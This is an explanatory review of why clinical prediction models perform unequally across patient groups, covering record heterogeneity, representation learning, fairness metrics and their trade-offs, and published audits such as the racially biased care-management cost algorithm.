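# Unequal performance of clinical prediction models across patient groups, and whether reducing data heterogeneity in learned representations narrows it

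## What clinical prediction models are and how patients and records differ

A clinical prediction model uses statistics or machine learning to estimate a patient's present or future health outcome, or the cost of their care, from recorded data. Hospitals can use these estimates to decide which patients need closer watching, and insurers use them to set payments. The models often err more for some groups of patients than for others. A performance gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure of a model's error or accuracy, such as the share of deaths it fails to flag. The gap arises partly because patients have different illnesses and partly because clinics test, code and bill them differently, which affects their records. One proposed remedy is to reduce heterogeneity in the representation, the list of numbers into which a model converts a record before making a prediction. Three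 different procedures fit this description, and evidence that one works does not show that the others do.

A clinical prediction model combines several predictors, such as age, family history, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate one person's risk (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*). PREDICT estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will survive five years. Some models instead estimate a quantity, such as a child's fat mass. Researchers have produced more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease alone, though very few models of any kind reach routine use. Collins and colleagues expect any model's performance to vary between populations, places and periods, so nobody can establish once and for all that a model is valid. Performance can vary in the same way between groups of patients in a single hospital.

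### Predicting a death and predicting a bill

One clinical prediction task is estimating a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, set up this task with records from MIMIC, a family of public databases from one Boston hospital. They make the prediction 24 hours after admission, for adults who are still in hospital. The model receives what the hospital entered over the preceding 365 days: demographic details, medical history, the units where the patient stayed, laboratory values and drugs. It returns the probability that the patient will die before discharge. Lee and colleagues removed diagnosis codes that carry the discharge date, since no doctor would have them on the first day.

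The model is a language model with some training on the hospital's notes but none on predicting death. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.926, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that in about 93% of random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died. But its predicted risks were far too high, averaging 31% when 2.6% of the patients died. A two-parameter adjustment fitted to local patients corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking. Comparing groups is complicated because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

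The timing of a model's inputs matters as much as their content. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.940 for intensive-care patients from a model that adds the text of clinical notes to laboratory values and severity scores. But the notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and the outcome included deaths during the stay. The model can sort past patients, but it could not have warned clinicians of those deaths.

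Models that use insurance claims can predict a sum of money. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (Morid and Liu Sheng, 2025) estimates each person's total health spending over the coming year from the codes, payments and dates on the previous year's claims. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that covers nearly everyone over 65, uses predictions of this kind to set the fixed amount it pays private Medicare Advantage plans in advance for each member. A plan loses money on members whose predicted costs are too low, so it has a reason to avoid similar people and to recruit those whose predicted costs are too high. About 5% of the US population accounts for roughly half of the country's health spending, so errors for the sickest patients involve large sums.

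### Hospital records and insurance claims

Hospital records are largely a by-product of care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes MIMIC-IV, which covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients from 2008 to 2019. The dataset contains admissions, transfers between wards, laboratory values, cultures, doctors' orders, the drugs that staff gave, and billing codes. For intensive care, it also includes bedside observations and infusions. The free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports. Patients died in 2.1% of all hospital stays and in 11.6% of intensive care stays. Some of the data exist for billing. Trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses to a stay, in an order that only roughly reflects their importance.

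An insurance claim is a request for payment. Medical claims, from hospitals and doctors, carry diagnosis codes, procedure codes and amounts, while pharmacy claims carry drug codes and amounts. Claims cover more providers than a hospital database, which mostly covers one institution, because an insurer receives claims from every provider who bills it. But they contain little clinical detail. According to ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021), a guide for researchers, Medicare's files lack blood pressure readings and test results, and a code for lung cancer doesn't include the stage. ResDAC adds that a field is generally more reliable if payment depends on it, and cautions that claims document the care a person received, not the care they needed.

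Claims also lose the connections between events. In an example from Morid and Liu Sheng, a patient has a laboratory test and two procedures with two providers on one day, then collects two drugs at a pharmacy. The insurer receives three claims with the same date, and they don't show which event came first, whether one doctor referred the patient to the other, or which visit led to which drug.

### How patients and their records differ

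Patient heterogeneity means real differences between patients in disease, severity, treatment and outcome. One scale, developed in workshops convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, groups patients into six levels of need: relatively healthy, simple chronic illness, minor complex chronic illness, major complex chronic illness, frail elderly, and disabled or with end-stage kidney disease. Morid and Liu Sheng call patients in the last three levels high-need.

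Data heterogeneity means differences in what staff record, how and how often they record it, and who records it. It includes the mixture of unlike codes within a single record and differences between hospitals, which may measure similar variables under different protocols (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*).

Two invented patients show how these factors combine. Ruth is 72 and has colon cancer, diabetes and failing kidneys. One Tuesday she sees her oncologist, has a scan at another clinic, talks to a dietitian and picks up four drugs. Her insurer receives many codes with the same date, and another batch the following week. Daniel is 58 and has diabetes and high blood pressure, both untreated because he puts off appointments he cannot afford. His record for the year has one entry, a visit for a cough. Ruth's record is longer and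 more mixed partly because she is sicker. Daniel's is short for a reason unrelated to his health, and it is identical to the one a healthy man with a cough would have left.

There is good evidence that patients like Ruth leave more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at a New York medical centre. They measured how ill each patient was by the anaesthetist's grading, which does not depend on the length of the file. In the year before the procedure, patients in the sickest of four classes had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with drug orders as those in the healthiest class, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and type of procedure.

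*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the hospital records of 134,513 Americans with the conditions they reported in a survey. Among people who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to pay for it, and of 41% of the rest. That difference is modest compared with the amount missing for everyone. The difference in predictions was larger, with a model for new diabetes catching 66% of cases among people without access problems and 57% among those who had delayed care.

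Recording can be much more selective than that. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared participants whose blood tests were all in the diabetic range. Diabetes was already on record for 20% of the tenth whose earlier records made a recorded diagnosis least likely, and for 98% of the tenth whose earlier records made it most likely. Some of this difference is circular, since people with a diagnosis then get more care. Poverty also does not always mean a thinner record. Among participants with blood tests in the anaemic range, 45% of the most deprived had anaemia on record, against 34% of the least deprived.

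Gaps in recording can also hide real differences in health. In *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026), neighbourhood disadvantage influenced both who visited a clinic and which tests doctors ordered. Correcting for both processes roughly doubled its estimated association with HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months.

If Daniel stays away from doctors again next year, his bills will stay low, and a low cost prediction will be accurate, but it can still be a poor measure of the care he needs. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that, for insurers' models generally, recorded costs reflect prices, access and benefit design as well as illness.

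### From codes to a prediction

Diagnosis codes are labels, so they cannot be averaged or compared by distance. Representation learning turns the codes into embeddings, which *KEEP* (2025) defines as compact vectors of real numbers. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (Oei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows the usual sequence of steps.

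The system keeps a table with a row of numbers for every medical code, random at first. For each code in a patient's record, it looks up the row and adds numbers for the patient's age and the visit's place in the sequence. A neural network called a transformer then adjusts each code's numbers based on the other codes in the record, so insulin can have different numbers when the record also contains a kidney diagnosis. The average over a visit's codes represents the visit, and the average over the visits represents the patient. A final step turns the patient's numbers into a prediction.

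In a simplified example with two numbers per code and no transformer, diabetes is (0.8, 0.1), insulin is (0.6, 0.3) and a sprained ankle is (0.1, 0.8). A visit with the diabetes and insulin codes is represented by their average, (0.7, 0.2). A second visit, with only the ankle code, is represented by (0.1, 0.8). The patient's representation is the average of the two visits, (0.4, 0.5). If the final step has weights 3 and −1 and a constant of −2, the score is 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into a risk of about 21%. Real systems use far more numbers per code.

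Training sets these numbers. Some models learn all the steps together from known outcomes. Oei and colleagues first train the network without outcomes, to fill in hidden codes, predict the next codes, and give similar representations to patients with similar recorded histories. The last task is meant to make Daniel's representation similar to those of other people with one recorded cough, most of whom are presumably healthy. Ruth's records pose a different problem because claims have dates but no visits. A model that averages by day would blend her oncology, scan and pharmacy codes into one set of numbers.

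### Three ways to reduce heterogeneity

*Separating kinds of data within a record* addresses Ruth's problem. The model processes diagnosis codes, procedure codes, drug codes and payments separately and then combines the results, as Morid and Liu Sheng's claims model does. This can be done without discarding information, and it requires no group labels. Patients with tangled records could gain the most. Daniel gains almost nothing, because processing his single code separately does not supply the missing ones.

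*Making groups look alike* means training the model so that its representations have the same distribution in, say, Black and white patients. Ideally, nobody could tell a patient's group from the representation. Some versions require the distributions to match only among patients with the same outcome. This training discards information. If one group has more kidney disease, any number that reflects kidney disease also correlates with group, so training pushes the model to make that number less informative. If the performance gap closes, it may be because predictions for the better-served group got worse.

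Some methods remove traces of the hospital from patient data. A mild form translates hospitals' local codes into standard ones. *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research* (2025) does this and builds a joint embedding without pooling individual records. A stronger form trains the model until its representation no longer reveals which hospital a record came from. Both could narrow a performance gap if one group mostly attends hospitals whose recording habits the model handles badly. They might also help poorer patients, who, according to *Bias in medical AI*, are more likely to get care at several institutions with different record systems. But the hospital can be informative. A patient at a transplant centre is probably sicker than the codes alone suggest, and a model that cannot detect the centre loses that information.

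Bi and colleagues express this kind of trade-off as θ_r = θ_0 + δ_r, where r is a unit such as a patient group or a hospital, θ_0 is the part of the predictive relationship that all units share, and δ_r is the unit's own departure from it. Setting every δ_r to zero biases the results for units that really differ, while leaving every δ_r free makes the estimates unstable, especially for small groups. A similar trade-off arises when a model has to ignore group or hospital. Separating kinds of data does not force that choice, which is one reason to expect it to affect a performance gap differently from making the model ignore group or hospital.

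### Which groups researchers compare

The size of a gap also depends on how researchers divide patients, commonly by race, sex or age. Researchers often use insurance as a crude proxy for income or access to care. MIMIC-IV, for example, classifies insurance as Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes), Medicare or "other", and "other" covers 53% of hospital stays. Zink and colleagues instead asked about access directly.

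Other studies divide patients by diagnosis or by severity of need. These divisions follow illness more closely, but they rely on the records whose quality is in doubt. The six-level severity scale requires hundreds of diagnosis and procedure codes. Daniel would count as relatively healthy based on his record, so a comparison by severity would include any prediction error about him in the wrong group.

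Algorithms can also look for groups that nobody specified in advance, and may find badly served patients whom the standard categories miss. But Bi and colleagues explain that a clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the population has none, and that testing for differences between clusters on the same data that produced them exaggerates those differences. Morid and Liu Sheng use a more limited method, scoring each patient by how mixed the codes in their record are and dividing patients into bands by that score. This takes no medical expertise, but it groups patients by a property of their records rather than of the patients themselves.

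## How performance gaps between patient groups are measured

After dividing patients into groups, researchers must choose what to compare, because the same model can show no gap on one measure and a wide gap on another. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients whose predicted risk of readmission exceeds a threshold. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, and 20% of group A and 10% of group B are readmitted. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who will be readmitted (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

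| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 80 |
| Missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Patients without the outcome | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 810 |
| All flagged patients | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66.7% | 47.1% |

### Error rates, flag rates and predictive value

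The false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses. It is 20% in both groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a framework for auditing clinical models, argue that this rate matters most for readmission, because a missed patient goes home without extra nursing visits or help with medication. They also prioritize it for sepsis alerts, with the alarm rate held fixed, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a fall of roughly 7.6% in survival.

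The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 10% in both groups. It tracks unnecessary care. When a model predicts who will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction, false negatives mean missed chances to step in early and false positives mean needless monitoring, according to *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026).

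Equalized odds requires the true positive rate (TPR, also called sensitivity) and the false positive rate (FPR) to be the same in every group. The usual measure of departure from it is the equalized odds difference, EOD = max(|TPR_a − TPR_b|, |FPR_a − FPR_b|), for groups a and b. The EOD is zero in the example. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, but here it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B. The measure compares how a hospital divides a service between groups, regardless of who needs it. Flagging 70 more patients in group B would achieve parity but add at least 50 false alarms, because the model missed only 20 patients in that group who will return. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where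 the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The same difficulty arises with any outcome that is actually more common in one group. Training a model to represent the groups similarly pushes it towards demographic parity.

Positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP), is the chance that a flag is right. A low PPV means wasted effort, and staff who find that more than half of group B's flags are false may start to ignore them. Negative predictive value (NPV), TN / (TN + FN), is the chance that an unflagged patient is safe, so a low NPV means false reassurance. NPV is 94.7% in group A and 97.6% in group B.

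### Ranking and calibration

Group AUROC is the AUROC calculated within one group, so both patients in every random pair belong to that group. The gap between groups a and b is |AUROC_a − AUROC_b|. A low AUROC in one group means the model is poor at picking out that group's sickest members, which matters when a clinic has few places and offers them to the patients with the highest scores.

But a group's AUROC doesn't compare its patients with those in other groups. If a model halved every predicted risk in group B, the group's AUROC would not change, even though far fewer of its patients would cross a fixed threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) reports a real case from US courts, in which the AUROC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

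A model is calibrated within group a if P(outcome | score = s, group = a) = s for every score s. For example, about 30% of the group's patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Collins and colleagues recommend plotting observed outcomes against predicted risks and give two numerical summaries. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average prediction with the average outcome. A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated.

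Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the whole range. An auditor sorts a group's patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of patients:

ECE_a = Σ_m (n_m / n_a) × |observed_m − predicted_m|

Maximum calibration error is the largest difference between predicted and observed risk in any bin. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% risk for 900 patients but predicts a 60% risk for another 100, of whom only 30% have the outcome. The expected calibration error is 3 percentage points and the maximum is 30. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the maximum was on average about five times the expected error, and the patient characteristics with the worst calibration often differed between the two measures.

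Roy and colleagues prioritize calibration in models that predict death in hospital. Doctors use the probability itself when they decide on intensive care or discuss the aims of treatment with families. If a model overestimates the risk for one group, patients in that group may receive too little treatment, even if the model ranks them correctly.

### Why the criteria conflict when prevalence differs

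In the example the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet its flags are less reliable in group B. False flags come from patients without the outcome, and group B has more of those patients and fewer true cases. Chouldechova expresses the link in one equation, where p is prevalence and FNR is the false negative rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group B to match group A's predictive value of 66.7% while keeping its sensitivity of 80%, its false positive rate would have to be (1/9) × (1/2) × 0.8, or 4.4%. The model would then make 40 false flags in group B instead of 90. But among patients who were not going to return, those in group A would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that sensitivity and predictive value can both be equal across groups with different prevalence if false positive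 rates differ. All three can be equal only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

Chouldechova derived the equation to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists showed that its error rates differed by race, and its defenders replied that its predictive value was equal across races. Both claims were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with different reoffending rates a score with equal predictive value could not have had equal error rates.

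Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores without a threshold. They require scores to be calibrated within each group and to meet two balance conditions. Patients with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must patients without it. Let μ be a group's prevalence, x the average score of patients with the outcome and y the average score of those without. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to μ, so μx + (1 − μ)y = μ, and therefore y = [μ / (1 − μ)] × (1 − x). This gives y = (1 − x)/4 for group A, where prevalence is 20%, and y = (1 − x)/9 for group B, where it is 10%. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that prediction is perfect.

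The result applies to any scores, including those based on human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity, since it would flag 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B. When prevalence differs, every imperfect model violates at least one criterion, so a violation of one criterion does not by itself show that a model is defective.

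### Net benefit, the worst-served group and levelling down

Net benefit combines true and false positives according to how much each matters. If doctors would act on a risk of t, they implicitly accept (1 − t)/t false alarms for each true case, so the formula for N patients is:

Net benefit = TP/N − [t / (1 − t)] × FP/N

With a threshold of 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true case. Net benefit is then 0.16 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.14 in group A and 0.0575 in group B. But Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, explain that these two numbers are not comparable. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. Their subgroup net benefit puts prevalence back in:

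sNB = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. The measure is 1 for a group free of the burden of the disease and 0 for a group in which everyone has the outcome and nobody receives treatment. If λ is 0.5, the model raises the measure from 0.80 to 0.87 for group A and from 0.90 to about 0.93 for group B, so group A gains more but remains worse off.

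Worst-group performance is the value of a chosen measure in the group where it is worst. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the maximin principle of improving worst-group performance with the egalitarian principle of making the gap between groups as small as possible. A hospital can shrink a gap by levelling down, which means making predictions worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other. Levelling down does not improve worst-group performance.

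Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used data on 477,558 UK volunteers to evaluate a model that chose people for a diabetes prevention programme. With no programme, subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 people in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Choosing a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 but harmed both groups through false positives, so reporting only the gap would make random selection look like an improvement.

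Some researchers compress the gaps between many groups into one index. The Error Distribution Disparity Index, which Wang, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *FairEHR-CLP*, introduced, tracks wrong predictions of any kind:

EDDI = (1/|S|) × Σ_s (ER_s − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER)

In this formula, |S| is the number of groups, ER_s is the share of wrong predictions in group s, and OER is the share of wrong predictions overall. As printed, the formula has no absolute value, so deviations in opposite directions can cancel. For example, two groups of equal size with error rates of 5% and 25% have an overall rate of 15% and an index of zero. With absolute values, the index would be about 0.12. The index also weights a missed death the same as a false alarm.

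Averaging the gaps between all pairs of groups partly hides a large gap. If sensitivity is 80% in three groups and 50% in a fourth, the largest gap is 30 points, but the average over all six pairs is 15.

### Errors in predicted costs

A model that predicts spending has no false negatives, so researchers measure the size of its errors. Mean absolute error is the average of |predicted − actual| in dollars. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the true cost before averaging:

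MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |predicted − actual| / actual

A model can look worse for one group by absolute error and for another by percentage error. Suppose Ruth, the patient with cancer, diabetes and kidney disease, costs her insurer $60,000 against a prediction of $48,000, and Daniel, who avoids doctors, costs $200 against a prediction of $300. Ruth's error is $12,000, or 20% of her true cost, while Daniel's is $100, or 50% of his. MAPE is undefined for people who cost nothing, so researchers need a rule for handling them. It also favours low predictions, because the error from an underestimate can't exceed 100% of the true cost, while the error from an overestimate has no limit.

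When predictions set payments, the direction of an error also matters. A plan is overpaid when the prediction exceeds the actual cost and underpaid when it falls short. Ruth's plan is underpaid by $12,000, while Daniel's is overpaid by $100. Researchers need to add up overpayments and underpayments separately because the two can cancel out. If plans are overpaid by $1,000 for half of a group's members and underpaid by $1,000 for the other half, the group's average net error is zero.

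The gap in cost-prediction error can also shrink in absolute terms while growing in relative terms. Suppose a new model cuts MAPE from 40% to 24% for high-need patients and from 20% to 8% for everyone else. The absolute gap falls from 20 percentage points to 16, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Predictions improve for both groups, and a reader can see this only if the study reports each group's error.

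### Thresholds, small groups and intersecting groups

Error rates, flag rates, predictive value and net benefit depend on the threshold for flagging a patient, while AUROC and calibration do not. An audit at a threshold that no clinic uses can therefore find a gap that doesn't occur in practice, or miss one that does.

A group's error rates also depend on how many low-risk people it includes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that adding such people lowers the group's false positive rate. If the hospital began scoring 300 more healthy people from group B and flagged none of them, the group's rate would drop from 10% to 7.5%, even though nothing would change for the people already in it.

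Estimates are less certain for small groups, and the precision of a false negative rate depends on how many patients in the group had the outcome. Group B has 100 such patients and the model misses 20, so the 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If the group were a tenth of the size and the model missed 2 of 10 such patients, the interval would run from about 3% to 56%.

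Hoche and colleagues estimate the gap itself with the bootstrap. They resample the patients at random many times, calculate the measure each time for the group and for everyone else, and subtract one median from the other. They advise developers to consider a gap's size and the number of patients it affects as well as its statistical significance. A trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large database.

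Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that an audit would detect 80% of the time. It is roughly 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. With the 100 cases in group B, this gives 18 percentage points, so an audit of the two invented groups would often miss a smaller gap in sensitivity. In their simulations, the test detected a true 5-point gap 73% of the time with 8,000 patients in each group and 88% with 12,000.

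Dividing patients by two characteristics at once makes the groups even smaller, but it can reveal gaps that dividing by either one alone would hide. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases among both older women and younger men, and 10% among both younger women and older men. If the four groups have equal numbers of cases, the model misses 20% of cases in each sex and each age band, so separate audits by sex and by age would show no gap.

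*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) partly addresses this problem by fitting a regression to all the evaluation data instead of analysing each group separately. This approach produced reliable estimates, with confidence intervals, even for groups of fewer than 25 people.

### Audits that come out clean

An audit may find no gap because none exists, because the groups were too small, or because the auditor examined the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues built a benchmark to distinguish these cases. They generated synthetic records for 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients per disease, and repeated this three times. The patients differed in 15 characteristics, including income, insurance, race and age. Because the researchers wrote the rules that produced the data, they knew which disparities were present. In one setting, they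 inflated certain values in a disadvantaged group's records after setting the outcomes, so that the model relied on a misleading signal. In another, they flipped about 40% of the recorded outcomes of uninsured patients to imitate poor documentation.

Group size strongly affected what the audit found. The largest equalized odds difference between racial groups averaged 0.274, but it was significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases because the smallest racial group had about nine patients with the outcome. The difference for food security was smaller, at 0.185, but was significant in all 16 diseases, with about 123 cases in the smallest group. The difference for age was 0.113 and never significant. But with about 30 cases in the smallest age group, the audit could reliably detect only differences above 0.33, so it could not show that the model performed equally well across age groups. For 12 of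 the 15 characteristics, the observed difference was below the detectable minimum.

Gaps were even harder to measure for combinations of characteristics. Grouping patients by both race and insurance produced a difference of 0.703, compared with 0.509 for insurance alone, but the smallest combined group had about three cases and the team did not test the result. The largest gap among 14 tiny groups tends to be big by chance.

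After an auditor finds a gap, a later stage of the audit tests for its cause. It replaces suspect values in the disadvantaged group's records with values typical of a reference group and measures how far the predictions move. In tests with the right columns and at most one planted cause at a time, this method classified all 144 cases correctly. The team then gave it unrelated columns in 48 runs that all contained a disparity caused by the model. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to faulty outcome labels in the other 12, and nothing in the output showed that the columns were wrong.

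The benchmark also showed that improving one measure may not improve another. Recalibrating the scores separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but it reduced the equalized odds difference, which measures gaps in error rates between groups, in only 19. The procedure would have looked successful if only calibration had been measured. Adding separate thresholds for each group reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.509 to 0.224.

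Because the patients are synthetic, these figures cannot be used to estimate how often hospital audits fail. The problem with small groups will arise in any real audit because it follows from arithmetic. The 36 false all-clears are weaker evidence, because the team chose the wrong columns on purpose and a careful auditor might choose better ones. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the number of cases in the smallest group, the smallest detectable gap and the list of columns with every result.

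### Whether equal performance is the right aim

Researchers disagree about whether a model should perform equally well in every group. Supporters of parity argue that if two patients have the same need, such as two people who will both return to hospital within a month, the chance that the model misses them should not depend on their group. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues argue that when a model decides who gets follow-up, equal error rates are a direct measure of equal access to it. Roy and colleagues add that when a readmission model misses more cases in a poorer group, more patients in that group miss out on help that hospitals introduced to close the gap between groups.

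The opposing argument is that even the best possible predictions usually have unequal error rates across groups. Suppose half the patients in one group have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, while in another group half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. Both groups have a prevalence of 50%, and the model predicts every patient's risk exactly. If it flags everyone above 50%, it misses 10% of the cases in the first group and 40% in the second, and the false positive rates are also 10% and 40%. Also flagging three quarters of the second group's patients with a 40% risk would reduce its missed cases to 10%, but raise its false positive rate to 85%. With the same data, the hospital can make both error rates equal only by making predictions worse for the first group.

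Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out how the best model would perform under several patterns of difference between groups. No pattern guaranteed that this model would perform equally across groups on every measure. Its error rates were guaranteed to be equal only when prevalence differed but patients with the same outcome had the same mix of characteristics in every group, and the model did not use group membership.

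Groups A and B could fit that pattern. If they do, adding each patient's group to the model's inputs would improve its predictions, because the same record implies a higher risk in group A, but it would also violate equalized odds. On this view, a model should be as accurate and well calibrated as possible for each group, even if its error rates differ between groups.

The argument assumes, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, that the data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, that the recorded outcomes are correct, and that accurate prediction serves the goal of fairness. Daniel's record violates the second assumption if nobody ever diagnoses his diabetes, since a model that predicts no diabetes then counts as correct. Even with correct outcomes, a group's risks may cluster around 50% because its members' records contain little information, not because their illness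 is hard to predict. The best accuracy attainable with existing data may then be well below what better records would allow. Such a gap is a reason to collect more data, and defenders of parity can fairly object to accepting it as natural.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a gap reflects the mix of patients. The auditor reweights the whole population until its recorded characteristics match those of the group in question. The auditor then calculates the model's performance in the reweighted population and subtracts it from the performance in the actual group. A difference near zero means the mix accounts for the gap.

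When this check was applied to US census data, differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income, but generally did not explain the gap in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. A model that fits the data badly can also pass the check, and the check cannot show whether one group's records are missing information.

Hoche and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept that some gaps come from biology or the course of a disease and are more important to document than to correct. For other gaps, they say developers should decide whether to shrink the gap or improve performance for the worst-served group. The second aim makes more sense when that group is large or faces serious harm. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) notes that the standard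 criteria use only predictions, outcomes and group labels, so they don't account for what a clinic does when a model flags a patient. Any parity criterion can be satisfied by making performance worse for the better-served group, so a narrower gap is an improvement only if performance has risen in the worse-served group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues see no conflict between helping the worst-off group and helping everyone when resources are unlimited, because a hospital can use whichever model works best for each group. They do see a conflict when resources are scarce. In their lung cancer example, with enough scans for only 3% of people, they compared the efficient ways of setting separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. The choice among these options changed subgroup net benefit in the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000 people,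 but changed net benefit in the whole population by at most 0.8 per 10,000.

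## What audits of clinical models have found

### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so some systems use a commercial algorithm to choose whom to enrol. In the best-known audit of a clinical model, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that was widely used. It predicted the outcome it was built to predict well, but among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

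The algorithm predicted medical spending, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that unequal access makes white patients more likely to seek treatment, so they cost more than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025). An audit that compared only the errors in predicted cost would have missed the bias, which appeared when the researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, a talk about the study, Obermeyer said that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from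 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the predicted outcome to a more direct measure of medical need made the selection fairer and more accurate, and they later developed a corrected algorithm. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes their caution that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Finding a better outcome may not take much data. The 2025 study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reported that samples this small are enough to identify the least biased of the three.

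In a June 2026 episode of a KFF podcast, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the health care industry had come since the original 2019 research. Most recent auditors have taken on a narrower task than the 2019 team, accepting the recorded outcome and comparing how well a model predicts it in each group.

### Death and readmission on hospital wards

Some audits have found only small differences in performance between patient groups. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, built a model of unplanned readmission within 30 days from 415,231 admissions in MIMIC-IV and audited it on the most recent 62,285. The largest gap in AUROC was 0.011 between racial and ethnic groups, 0.012 between age groups, 0.001 between men and women, and 0.030 between types of insurance. The model missed 38.6% of readmissions among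 white patients and 38.7% among Black patients.

The widest racial gap in the false negative rate was 3.4 percentage points, between Asian patients and those whose race was "other" or unknown. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If Asian patients were readmitted at the average rate of 18%, the test data contain about 350 of their readmissions, and the margin of error on their false negative rate is about 5 points either way.

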